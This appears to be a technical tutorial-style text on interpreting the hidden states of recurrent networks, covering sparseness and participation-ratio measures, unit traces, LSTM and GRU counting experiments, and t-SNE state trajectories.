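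Neuroscientists use separate terms for the two properties. Lifetime sparseness describes one unit's responses to many stimuli, and population sparseness describes many units' responses to one stimulus. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with the same formula,

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n},$$

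where the $r_i$ are the $n$ responses, and $S$ runs from 0 when all responses are equal to 1 when only one differs from zero. For LSTM cells, $r_i$ would be the absolute value. In the example, lifetime sparseness is about 0.9 for every cell in both arrangements. Population sparseness in a frame with any activity is 1 in the first arrangement and 0 in the second. Real codes can diverge in this way as well: *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes.

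A histogram of the values of all 512 units at a single frame, repeated for many frames, would be better evidence for "a few strongly active cells" than a histogram for each unit, but it would not show what those cells encode.

### Two codes with the same histograms

A small example shows how much we cannot learn from the histograms. Suppose a layer has seven units, each either −1 or +1, and must store one of eight equally likely messages. Each message can be written as three bits, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, each −1 or +1.

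In code A, three units hold the three bits and the other four flip at random. In code B, the seven units are the three bits and all their products:

| Message | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | $b_1b_2$ | $b_1b_3$ | $b_2b_3$ | $b_1b_2b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
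| 5 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

Each column has four pluses and four minuses, so every unit in code B is at +1 half the time and −1 half the time, like every unit in code A. All fourteen histograms are the same, with two equal bars at the ends. This pattern is an idealised version of what Tang and colleagues saw in the GRU.

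We can silence one unit by fixing it at zero. In code A, silencing the unit for $b_1$ destroys that bit. Messages 1 and 5 become indistinguishable, as do three other pairs, so the best possible guess is right half the time. Silencing one of the random units loses no information. In code B, silencing any single unit loses no information, because any two rows of the table differ in exactly four places and would still differ in at least three. All eight messages would remain distinguishable even with three units silenced. Code B is a small version of the Hadamard code, an error-correcting code that NASA's Mariner 9 probe used in 1971 to send photographs of Mars over a noisy link.

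So a GRU-like histogram is compatible with either a code in which each bit depends on a single unit or one in which the message survives the loss of any unit. The histograms from the speech experiment cannot show whether its GRU was closer to A or to B.

"Loses nothing" means that the information can be recovered in principle, but a real network has to recover it with particular weights. Suppose the next layer scores each of the eight messages by multiplying the seven units by that message's row and adding up. With all units working, the right message scores 7 and every other scores −1. With one unit silent, the right message scores 6 and the others 0 or −2, so the network still makes no errors. But if the next layer needs only $b_1$ and reads it directly from the first unit, silencing that unit removes a value that no weighted sum of the other six can replace, because none of them is correlated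 with $b_1$. The layer would have to multiply units together, for example $b_2$ by $b_1b_2$.

Storing the products helps when all units work. One weighted sum and a threshold can answer any of the 256 possible yes-or-no questions about the eight messages with code B, but only 104 of them with code A. For instance, code B has a unit that shows whether $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal, but a single weighted sum cannot determine this from code A. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) describes an argument by Rigotti and colleagues that neurons in the brain mix signals for this reason.

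### The participation ratio

Histograms treat units separately, so an obvious next step is to measure how the units vary together. A common summary is the participation ratio. It starts from the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. The matrix has one eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each independent direction of variation, equal to the variance in that direction, and the participation ratio is

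$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if one of the $n$ shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$. The ratio therefore works like a soft count of the directions in use.

The participation ratio is 7 for both codes above, so a high value is not evidence of a distributed code. In code A, all seven units are independent. In code B, the product of two different units is always a third unit ($b_1$ times $b_1b_2$ is $b_2$), which averages zero over the eight messages, so every pair is uncorrelated. Both covariance matrices therefore have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all seven eigenvalues are 1 and the ratio is $7^2/7 = 7$.

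Three bits therefore fill seven dimensions in code B, and nine bits encoded the same way would fill 511, almost all the dimensions of a layer in the speech networks. Similar growth occurs in more realistic codes. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* shows that, for several codes studied in neuroscience, the number of dimensions found by covariance-based methods grows at least exponentially with the number of underlying variables, even when the code is not sparse.

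The participation ratio also cannot show which units hold information, because a rotation that spreads one unit's content over hundreds of units leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged.

Differences in scale between units can also lower the participation ratio. If a single unit in either code takes the values −10 and +10 instead of −1 and +1, its variance rises from 1 to 100 and the ratio drops from 7 to $106^2/10{,}006 \approx 1.1$, although the stored information hasn't changed. An LSTM with a few large cells could get a low ratio for this reason alone. So could a GRU in which one unit switches between −1 and +1 while the others stay within ±0.1, because only the relative sizes of the variances count. Anyone comparing the two designs should therefore first rescale every unit to the same variance. The ratio also depends on the number of units measured. A sample of 50 units can never give a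 ratio above 50, and *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reports a strong dependence on how many neurons the experimenters recorded.

### Measures that look beyond pairs

The two codes differ when three units are considered together. In code B, the product of $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_1b_2$ is always +1, while in code A the product of any three units is +1 only half the time. Recurrent networks can have such dependencies. *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compared averages over pairs with the full mutual information between successive states in groups of five neurons, and found a regime in which higher-order correlations made the pairwise measures unsuitable.

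Counting whole patterns also distinguishes the codes, since code A produces all 128 possible patterns of seven units and code B produces only eight. Counting is impractical for a layer of 512 continuous values because almost no pattern would occur twice. *Compression Through Time* (2026) avoids this problem by studying LSTMs with binary hidden states, for which reliable estimates are possible. On some datasets, the entropy of the last recurrent layer, a measure of how varied its patterns are, rose and then fell as the network read more of the sequence. A histogram pooled over all time steps would blend those two phases.

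Still, a count of patterns doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise, and code A's extra patterns are all noise. It is more direct to measure how much information each unit holds about a known fact. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, did this for controllers with ten hidden units that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They calculated how much information each unit held about a block's size, direction and position beyond what the sensors currently showed. Among controllers that solved the task perfectly, LSTMs spread this information less than plain recurrent networks did, but more than networks of logic gates did.

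This partly supports the idea that LSTM codes are relatively localised. However, the study had no GRU, and it used a genetic algorithm to choose the weights instead of the usual gradient training. Hintze and colleagues also found that the types of controller with more spread-out information coped worse with random sensor errors. This points away from the account of Tang and colleagues, who linked the LSTM to both localised information and greater sensitivity to noise. But Hintze and colleagues measured the accuracy of decisions, while Tang and colleagues measured how long a disturbance stayed in the state.

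Even this measure can't distinguish codes A and B if the facts of interest are the three bits. The unit $b_1b_2$ gives no information about $b_1$ when $b_2$ is unknown, and the same is true of every other product. Both codes therefore appear to have one unit for each bit and four units with no information about any single bit. Telling them apart requires a decoder that reads several units together or an experiment that silences units.

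### Responses to words in RNNVis

Another way to improve on plain histograms is to sort the values by input, so that each plot at least connects a unit to something it may represent. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a visualisation tool called RNNVis on this idea. They defined a unit's response to a word as the change in the unit's value when the network reads that word, and averaged it over every occurrence:

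$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,x_t = w}\left(h_t - h_{t-1}\right),$$

where $N_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears. For LSTMs they used the cell state $c$ in place of $h$. The tool then groups units that respond to similar words.

A unit's average response to a symbol can be small even when each response is strong. For example, a unit that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks jumps from −1 to +1 at the opening mark and back to −1 at the closing mark. If both marks are the same symbol, these responses average to zero, even though the unit responds to no other symbol. RNNVis also plots the spread of responses, which would be wide for such a unit.

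Ming and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. One co-author, a deep learning researcher, then used the tool to compare them. The plain recurrent network's state changed strongly at every word. The LSTM's responses were weaker and sparser, which the researcher connected to its longer memory. The GRU's responses were widely spread, but their shape and range were closer to the LSTM's. Ming and colleagues suggested that this might explain the "similar performances" of GRUs and LSTMs. As evidence that the two perform similarly, they cited *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015).

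Their own LSTM performed much better than their GRU. With two layers of 600 units each, the LSTM had a test perplexity of 93.5, the GRU 116.4 and the plain network 119.9. The GRU's improvement over the plain network was only about an eighth of the LSTM's, and even an LSTM with just 200 units per layer did slightly better than the GRU, at 115.7.

The study they cited also provides weaker support than it seems to. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that the GRU beat the standard LSTM on their other main tasks but not on language modelling. On the Penn Treebank, the two performed almost equally with 5 million parameters, but the LSTM was clearly better with 20 million parameters and dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. The GRU did better in other experiments on the same text, such as those with the baseline networks in *Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network* (2017).

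| Test perplexity on the Penn Treebank | LSTM | GRU | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, 600 units per layer | 93.5 | 116.4 | 119.9 |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 20 million parameters | 81.4 | 91.7 | 97.7 |
| *Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network*, baselines | 108.3 | 97.8 | – |

Much of this variation probably comes from tuning. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) trained a GRU on Wikipedia text with settings close to those of an earlier LSTM and got a validation perplexity of 118.4, against 52.1 for the LSTM. The paper attributes the gap to the lack of tuning for the GRU, since the LSTM was the best of 68 combinations of settings. The GRU in RNNVis may also have lacked tuning, which would make its perplexity a poor measure of what GRUs can do. But the response plots came from that same network, so they can't explain better performance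 than it achieved.

The plots could equally have supported the opposite explanation. The GRU's responses were widely spread, like those of the plain network, and someone who had looked at the perplexities first might have blamed that spread for the GRU's weak result.

RNNVis was more convincing on the narrower question of what was wrong with one network's training data. In a GRU that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, the display showed few strongly negative words, and "bad" and "worst" were missing. Ming and colleagues checked the training data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, though the balancing may have changed the test reviews too.

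## Plotting single units over time

A unit trace plots the value of one unit at each frame of a single sequence, so it shows the order of the values, which a histogram leaves out. For speech, the trace is placed above the phone labels for the same frames so that readers can match each jump to a sound. Plotting the unit's gates on the same time axis shows whether a value was held or rewritten. Speech synthesis researchers have plotted forget gates this way and changed the network based on what they saw. For text, a common alternative is to colour each character by the unit's value at that point.

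A heat map shows many traces at once, with a row for each unit, a column for each frame and a colour for each value. A layer of 512 units over a 7-second utterance fits into one picture of 512 rows and 700 columns. If all rows share one colour scale, a single LSTM cell that reaches 50 makes the rest look like zero. Giving each row its own scale avoids this, but then a cell that only moves between −0.02 and 0.02 looks as active as the large one. Printing each row's maximum beside it mostly solves that problem.

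Unit numbers are arbitrary, so it is natural to sort the rows, often by the frame at which each unit peaks. But this sorting puts the peaks on a diagonal even if the values are pure noise, which makes the units look as if they become active one after another. The diagonal is real if it still appears when the row order from one recording of a sentence is applied to a second recording of the same sentence.

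The sign of a trace is also arbitrary. Reversing the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate, and of all the weights applied to the unit's value, flips its trace without changing the network's output. A unit whose value drops during vowels can therefore detect them just as well as one whose value rises.

### Choosing which units to show

When a network has hundreds of units, some will seem to follow almost any feature. Suppose the units and the feature change so slowly that a recording contains only about 20 effectively independent stretches. Even if 512 independent units are all unrelated to the feature, the best match among them will typically have a correlation of about 0.65 with it. The two lines would look convincingly related when plotted together, but the correlation would probably disappear on a new recording.

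Karpathy (2015) was open about this kind of selection in a blog post that made coloured text popular. He showed four units from a network trained on Wikipedia because they looked interesting or interpretable, and noted that "many also aren't". One was active inside web addresses, and another changed steadily from the opening to the closing of a link in double square brackets. He estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable, and called a lot of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy". At that rate, a layer of 512 cells would have about 26 interpretable ones, and a random sample of 50 would contain two or three on average.

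Showing a cell because it is interesting is fine if the claim is only that such cells exist. A general claim about how a network stores information needs a rule for selecting units that is fixed in advance. The simplest rule is to choose units at random and plot every one chosen. If the aim is to find units that track a particular feature, a better rule is to score all units against the feature on some of the utterances, report the full distribution of scores, and plot the best units on utterances not used for scoring. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline.

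### Cells that follow quotes, brackets and line length

The best-known traces come from Karpathy and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by $\tanh(c)$ and found LSTM cells whose behaviour was easy to interpret. One cell switched on inside quotation marks, and others inside comments or the brackets after an "if". Another cell's activation grew with the depth of indentation in the code. A cell that tracked line length started high after each line break and fell with every character until the next break.

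The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then work on longer ones too. This is plausible and fits the later finding by Fan and colleagues that short examples can teach a network to handle long ones. If nothing was added to the cell during the quotation, its forget gate would have to average about 0.997 to keep even half of the cell's value. However, the colours are a poor guide to how much survived, because $\tanh(c)$ is almost the same for any cell value above 3.

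The line-length cell may track position by decaying steadily rather than by counting characters. If a unit jumps to 1 at each line break and is then multiplied by 0.98 at each character, it falls to 0.24 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in the *War and Peace* file. Its value therefore indicates the position in the line. A GRU unit could do the same by lowering $z$ at the line break and holding it at 0.98 afterwards.

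Karpathy and colleagues published no such traces for GRUs, so their plots can't establish that readable cells are unique to LSTMs. Their LSTMs also didn't predict text better than their GRUs. With three layers and the largest parameter budget, the GRU had a test loss of 1.077 on *War and Peace*, compared with 1.082 for the LSTM, and 0.829 on the Linux code, compared with 0.846 (lower is better).

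They also checked whether the LSTM's predictions depended on distant text by comparing it with a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*. In the Linux code, a closing brace can come hundreds of characters after the opening brace. When the two were within 20 characters of each other, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting the closing brace. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly declined. This is good evidence that the network as a whole uses long-range information, but it doesn't show that the cells in the pictures supply it.

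### Gate saturation plots

It is hard to read many gate traces at once, so Karpathy and colleagues summarised each gate by the share of time it is above 0.9 and the share of time it is below 0.1. A gate saturation plot shows the first share on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. A gate that is nearly always open lies at the bottom right, one that is nearly always closed lies at the top left, and one that is usually in between lies near the origin. No point can lie above the diagonal joining the bottom right and top left corners, since the two shares cannot add up to more than 1.

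Several of the LSTM's forget gates were at the bottom right. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which add up whatever the input gate lets in and lose almost nothing. No forget gate was at the top left, so no cell discarded its previous value at every step. No output gate was permanently open or closed.

The threshold of 0.9 is too low to show that a cell is a near-perfect integrator. Forget gates fixed at 0.91 and 0.999 would appear at the same point in the plot, but their half-lives are about 7 and 693 characters. Plotting the distribution of half-lives, or at least adding a second threshold at 0.99, would separate them.

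In every model, the gates in the first layer were much less saturated than those in the other layers. Karpathy and colleagues could not explain this. As mentioned earlier, they also concluded from the GRU's plot that its first layer barely used its previous state. They pointed to the update gates and to the fact that the reset gates were almost never above 0.9.

That reading seems too strong. The update gates show only that the retention factor was rarely above 0.9, which makes a half-life of more than about 7 characters unlikely on the direct path. But a retention factor of 0.8 would also fit, and it gives a half-life of 3 characters, which is useful for spelling words. A reset gate at 0.5 also still lets half of the old state into the candidate. A layer that ignored its past would need gates close to the opposite ends of their ranges, and gates can stay away from one end without being close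 to the other.

### Why a GRU unit cannot count without limit

The strongest evidence for localised memory in LSTMs comes from a task where we can predict from the equations what a trace should look like. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise strings of the form $a^nb^n$, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The obvious method is to read from left to right, counting up on every a and down on every b, and accept the string if the count ends at zero.

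One LSTM cell can do this. With $f = 1$, $i = 1$ and a candidate of $+1$ or $-1$, the update becomes

$$c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1.$$

All of these settings are at the limits of their ranges, where a sigmoid or tanh is nearly flat, so when the input is large, small disturbances barely change the output. The rest of the network only needs a signal for whether the count is zero, and $\tanh(c)$ provides one because it changes steeply around zero. It barely changes at larger values, so Weiss and colleagues were right to plot $c$. A plot of $\tanh(c)$ would show the same counter as a flat line near 1 that drops at the end.

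For a GRU unit, rearranging the update equation gives the size of each step:

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1 - z_t)(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}).$$

The size of each step depends on the unit's current value. Suppose $z$ is always 0.99 and the candidate is $+1$ for an a and $-1$ for a b. The first a moves the unit from 0 to 0.01, but the steps get smaller as the unit approaches 1. After 50 a's it is at 0.39. The steps down from there are larger than the steps up were, because the candidate is now further away, so only 33 b's are needed to bring the unit back to zero.

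To count in equal steps of size $\delta$, a GRU would need a candidate of exactly $h_{t-1} \pm \delta/(1-z)$ at every value of $h_{t-1}$. It can approximate this while the candidate stays in the middle of the tanh curve, which is almost straight. But the steps then have to be small enough for the largest count to fit in that range, and the gates have to stay at precise intermediate values, which Weiss and colleagues expect to be hard to learn and maintain. They predict that a GRU can learn to count to roughly the largest number in its training data and not far beyond.

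The idea that LSTMs can count without limit is also an idealisation, because in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 stops having any effect at about 16.8 million. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice of arithmetic can determine what a network can compute. Diagonal state-space models, a class of recurrent network, can implement counters that wrap around at an even number when the recurrence uses unsigned integers, but not when it uses floating-point numbers. In the experiments on LSTMs and GRUs, counting failed far below 16.8 million, for other reasons.

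### The counting experiment

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of 10 units, on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100. They trained another pair on $a^nb^nc^n$, which requires two counters, with $n$ up to 50. They plotted all 10 units of each network rather than a selection.

When the LSTM for $a^nb^n$ reads a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's, the values of some cells climb steadily and then descend. In the other LSTM, two cells stand out as counters, the number its task requires. The GRU traces are much harder to read. On $a^nb^n$, some units may be counting within a narrow range, but they become erratic after about 1,750 symbols.

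The networks' decisions differed too:

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$: accepts one b too many | above $n = 256$ | above $n = 38$ |
| $a^nb^n$: rejects correct strings | above $n = 256$ | above $n = 198$ |
| $a^nb^n$: test accuracy | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: accepts wrong strings | above $n = 100$ | from $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$ or earlier |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: rejects correct strings | above $n = 120$ | above $n = 63$ |
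| $a^nb^nc^n$: test accuracy | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU's test accuracies are worse than they look. Each test string had $n+i$ a's, $n+j$ b's and, for the longer pattern, $n+k$ c's, with each offset drawn at random between −2 and 2. If the five whole-number offsets were equally likely, only a fifth of the $a^nb^n$ strings matched the pattern, so a network that rejected every string would have scored 80%. For $a^nb^nc^n$ it would have scored 96%, well above the GRU's 86.9%.

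The GRU made mistakes at $n = 39$ even though its training data went up to 100 and training continued until it got every example in the development set right. The likely reason is that its negative examples were too easy. Weiss and colleagues drew the numbers of a's and b's independently, so only about one pair in a hundred would have exactly one b too many. A network could do very well on the negative examples with an approximate count. The LSTM learned a much more exact count from the same examples, presumably because adding equal steps is the easiest thing for its cells to do.

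### An imperfect counter

The LSTM's counter was not exact either. Weiss and colleagues explain its errors by gates that were not fully saturated, and give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the cell stands at

$$100 \times 0.99 - 100 \times 0.98 = 1.0$$

instead of zero. One more b takes it to 0.02. The network is therefore off by one: it rejects $a^{100}b^{100}$ and accepts $a^{100}b^{101}$. The real LSTM made this very mistake above $n = 256$. If its decisions changed when the leftover reached half a step, its upward and downward steps differed by only about 0.002.

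A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error, because the cell loses a share of its value at every symbol. With equal steps of 1 and a forget gate at $1-\varepsilon$, the cell ends up at roughly $-n^2\varepsilon$ after $n$ a's and $n$ b's. A gate at 0.999 makes the count wrong by about 9 at $n = 100$. To keep the error below half a step at $n = 256$, the gate would have to stay above 0.99999, unless unequal steps compensated. That requires an input to the sigmoid of about 12, where the curve is so flat that the gradient is almost zero and training can barely move the gate closer to 1.

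This trace is more persuasive than the quote cell because a reader could have predicted it from the equations before seeing the data, including the number of counting cells, whereas someone found the quote cell's pattern first and named it afterwards. The networks' behaviour also matches the prediction in detail. The LSTM's first errors are off by one symbol, as expected of a counter that drifts slowly, and the GRU loses precision much earlier. The LSTM gets $a^{1000}b^{1000}$ wrong, but the plot for that string still clearly has the slope of a counter.

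### Later counting experiments

Other groups have since repeated the comparison with brackets, where the count can go up and down many times. A string such as (()()) is balanced if the number of open brackets never goes below zero and ends at zero. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on balanced strings of up to 50 brackets. On new strings of that length, LSTMs and GRUs both had a median accuracy of 100%. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, the median stayed at 100% for the LSTMs and fell to 84.38% for the GRUs. An LSTM with a single unit could learn the task.

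They also trained networks with eight units on strings that mix six kinds of bracket, each of which has to balance separately. For one LSTM, they plotted six of the eight cells beside dashed lines showing the true number of open brackets of each kind, and the lines ran closely parallel. Drawing the predicted quantity next to the trace is useful because it lets the reader see every deviation. On long strings of this kind, the median accuracy was 98.14% for LSTMs and 85.14% for GRUs. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

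In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten one-unit LSTMs and ten one-unit GRUs on strings of up to 50 brackets, then tested how far they could count on strings of 1,000. Every network failed on every test string. On average, the LSTMs made their first error after 917 brackets and the GRUs after 473.

The positions of the errors fit the equations well. Given 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their downward steps were slightly larger than their upward steps. A leaking forget gate would have the same effect. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began because their downward steps were relatively large when the count was high, as in the example with 50 a's and 33 b's. El-Naggar and colleagues found gate or candidate saturation in only a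 few of the networks they inspected.

Longer training may not fix this. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes an LSTM, built by hand from the recipe of Weiss and colleagues, that recognises $a^nb^n$ perfectly. This network is not an optimum of the standard training objectives, even with the usual penalties on large weights, so training would move away from it. It becomes an optimum if the objective instead rewards a short description of the network and the data together.

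Test results depend heavily on how far the test goes beyond the training range. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024), LSTMs and plain recurrent networks trained on counts up to 50 could both continue to 100, at least in the best of five runs. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba did worse. Doubling the range is a fairly mild test. El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs also passed it, but they failed at twenty times the training length.

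### Counts that no single unit holds

A GRU can keep a count even when the traces of its single units are unreadable. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained GRUs and LSTMs to produce as many response symbols as they had just seen, from 1 to 20. They then searched for a rotation of the state that gathered the count into a few directions, copied that part of the state from one sequence into another, and checked whether the network produced the number of responses that the copied count implied. In the recurrent networks they found a single count, held in directions that combine many units, that rises while the symbols arrive and falls during the response. How well this description fitted varied with the task and the size of the network.

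This is compatible with the results of Weiss and colleagues, because a count of 20 fits easily into a bounded range. But it makes a messy plot weaker evidence that a mechanism is missing. The GRU that looked uninterpretable in 2018 may have contained an orderly but imprecise counter along a direction that combines several units.

In principle, a bounded network could also count to large numbers by spreading the digits of a binary number over several units, since 10 units have 1,024 combinations of signs. Weiss and colleagues proved that a plain ungated network cannot count both up and down this way with three or more digits. In a three-digit counter at 1 (001), counting up gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must push the middle digit higher than the "down" symbol does. At 3 (011), counting up gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so "up" must push it lower. A plain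 network cannot meet both requirements, because the difference between the two pushes is the same in every state. In a GRU, the gates make a symbol's effect depend on the state, so the proof does not apply. There, Weiss and colleagues argue only that training on short strings would put no pressure on a network to learn to carry into digits it has never needed.

LSTMs don't always dedicate a cell to a count either. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) trained a network containing an LSTM to count up to ten objects from a robot arm's camera and movements. The LSTM's state rotated by about 30.6 degrees for each object, so ten objects took it most of the way around a circle. Their method was designed to look for rotations, so a comparison with an untrained network would be useful. Still, the result suggests that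 an LSTM may use a different code when the count has a known maximum and each number requires a different output.

Even the line-length cell looks less conclusive after *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a Transformer made by Anthropic, decides when to break a line. The model's count of the characters in a line follows a twisting curve through about six dimensions, and removing those dimensions mainly damages the prediction of line breaks. Yet a weighted sum of the model's internal values predicts the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985), which could suggest that the count is stored along a single straight line. A Transformer has no LSTM cells, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But a cell that tracks line length in an LSTM could also be one coordinate of a larger pattern, and a trace of that cell alone would look the same.

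### From counting to speech

The counting experiments show that an LSTM can learn a localised, long-lasting memory that a GRU unit cannot match at high counts, but they are much weaker evidence about what LSTMs usually do. Weiss and colleagues chose a task that can hardly be solved without a counter, and trained networks with 10 units and little else to store. Speech recognition does not obviously require counting to 256, and a phone of 50 frames is well within the range where GRUs count tolerably. Suzgun and colleagues also tested strings with two kinds of bracket that must close in the right order, which requires more than counting, and both designs failed. Median accuracy on long strings was 0.20% for LSTMs and 0.05% for GRUs, and the LSTM traces were complicated and had no clear interpretation.

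A clear trace can also belong to a unit the network doesn't need. In some of the networks that Suzgun and colleagues trained on balanced brackets, certain cells counted the total length of the string, which is irrelevant to whether the brackets balance. Someone who saw only those traces might have concluded that the network solves the task by measuring length. Silencing the cell would test whether the network relies on it. Even if it does, the trace shows only how the network remembers one feature, which is why Andreas Madsen objects to using such plots as evidence about memory in general.

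## Drawing the whole state over time with t-SNE

A unit trace shows one of a layer's 512 values, so it misses anything the network stores across many units. A state trajectory uses all 512 values. The values at each frame are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the state follows a path through that space over an utterance. Drawing the path on a page requires reducing each point to two coordinates, which always loses some information. Tang and colleagues reduced the points with t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008).

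### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE converts distances between points into probabilities, both in the original space and on the plane. It then moves the points on the plane until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

Let $s_i$ be the state at frame $i$. For each frame, t-SNE centres a bell curve on $s_i$ and gives every other frame a share according to the height of the curve at that frame:

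$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert s_i - s_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

This is the probability of picking frame $j$ as a neighbour of frame $i$ when closer frames are more likely to be picked. The width $\sigma_i$ (unrelated to the function $\sigma$ in the gate equations) sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose there are only three other frames, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. With a width of 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

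Users don't choose the widths directly. They choose a perplexity, defined as

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

A frame with $k$ equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of $k$, so perplexity measures the effective number of neighbours. It is the same quantity as a language model's perplexity, but computed over frames instead of words. In the example, doubling the width raises the perplexity from 1.7 to 2.8. For each frame, the program searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, so a frame in a crowded region gets a narrow curve and an isolated frame gets a wide one.

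The share that frame $i$ gives to $j$ can differ from the share that $j$ gives to $i$. For $n$ frames, t-SNE therefore combines them into one similarity per pair:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the plane, each frame has a position $y_i$, and a different curve converts distance into similarity:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

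This curve has heavy tails, so it falls slowly at large distances. A bell curve of the form $\exp(-d^2)$ drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of 2.1, while this one drops that far only at 9.9. The slow fall compensates for the lack of room on a plane, where only three points can all be equally far from each other, compared with eleven in ten dimensions. Heavy tails let t-SNE put moderately distant frames much further apart, which leaves space to arrange the close ones.

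The remaining step is to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical. Placing close neighbours far apart costs a lot, while placing distant frames close together costs little, so the method mainly preserves neighbourhoods. The gradient shows how each point moves:

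$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

The program takes small steps against this gradient. Two points attract each other if they are less similar on the plane than in the original space, and repel each other if they are more similar.

Van der Maaten and Hinton placed the points at random positions, tightly packed around the centre, and then moved them in 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move past each other. The result depends on the starting positions because the divergence has many local minima, which are arrangements that no small move can improve.

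### From a map to a trajectory

The recipe for a state trajectory has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on an utterance and save the chosen state vector of one layer at every frame. A 7-second utterance gives a table with 700 rows and 512 columns.
2. If the table is large, reduce it to about 30 columns with principal component analysis, described below. Van der Maaten and Hinton did this to save time and suppress noise.
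3. Run t-SNE, which returns two coordinates for each row.
4. Plot the points, join them in time order and colour them by time or by phone.

Colouring the path by time shows its direction and where it returns to an earlier region. Colouring it by phone shows whether the same sound brings the state back to the same place. Drawing the points as well as the lines helps, because a long line between two consecutive frames can look like gradual movement even though no states were recorded between them.

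t-SNE never receives the order of the frames. The formulas contain only distances between states, so shuffling the rows of the table leaves the divergence to be minimised unchanged. The order enters in the fourth step, when the researcher draws the lines.

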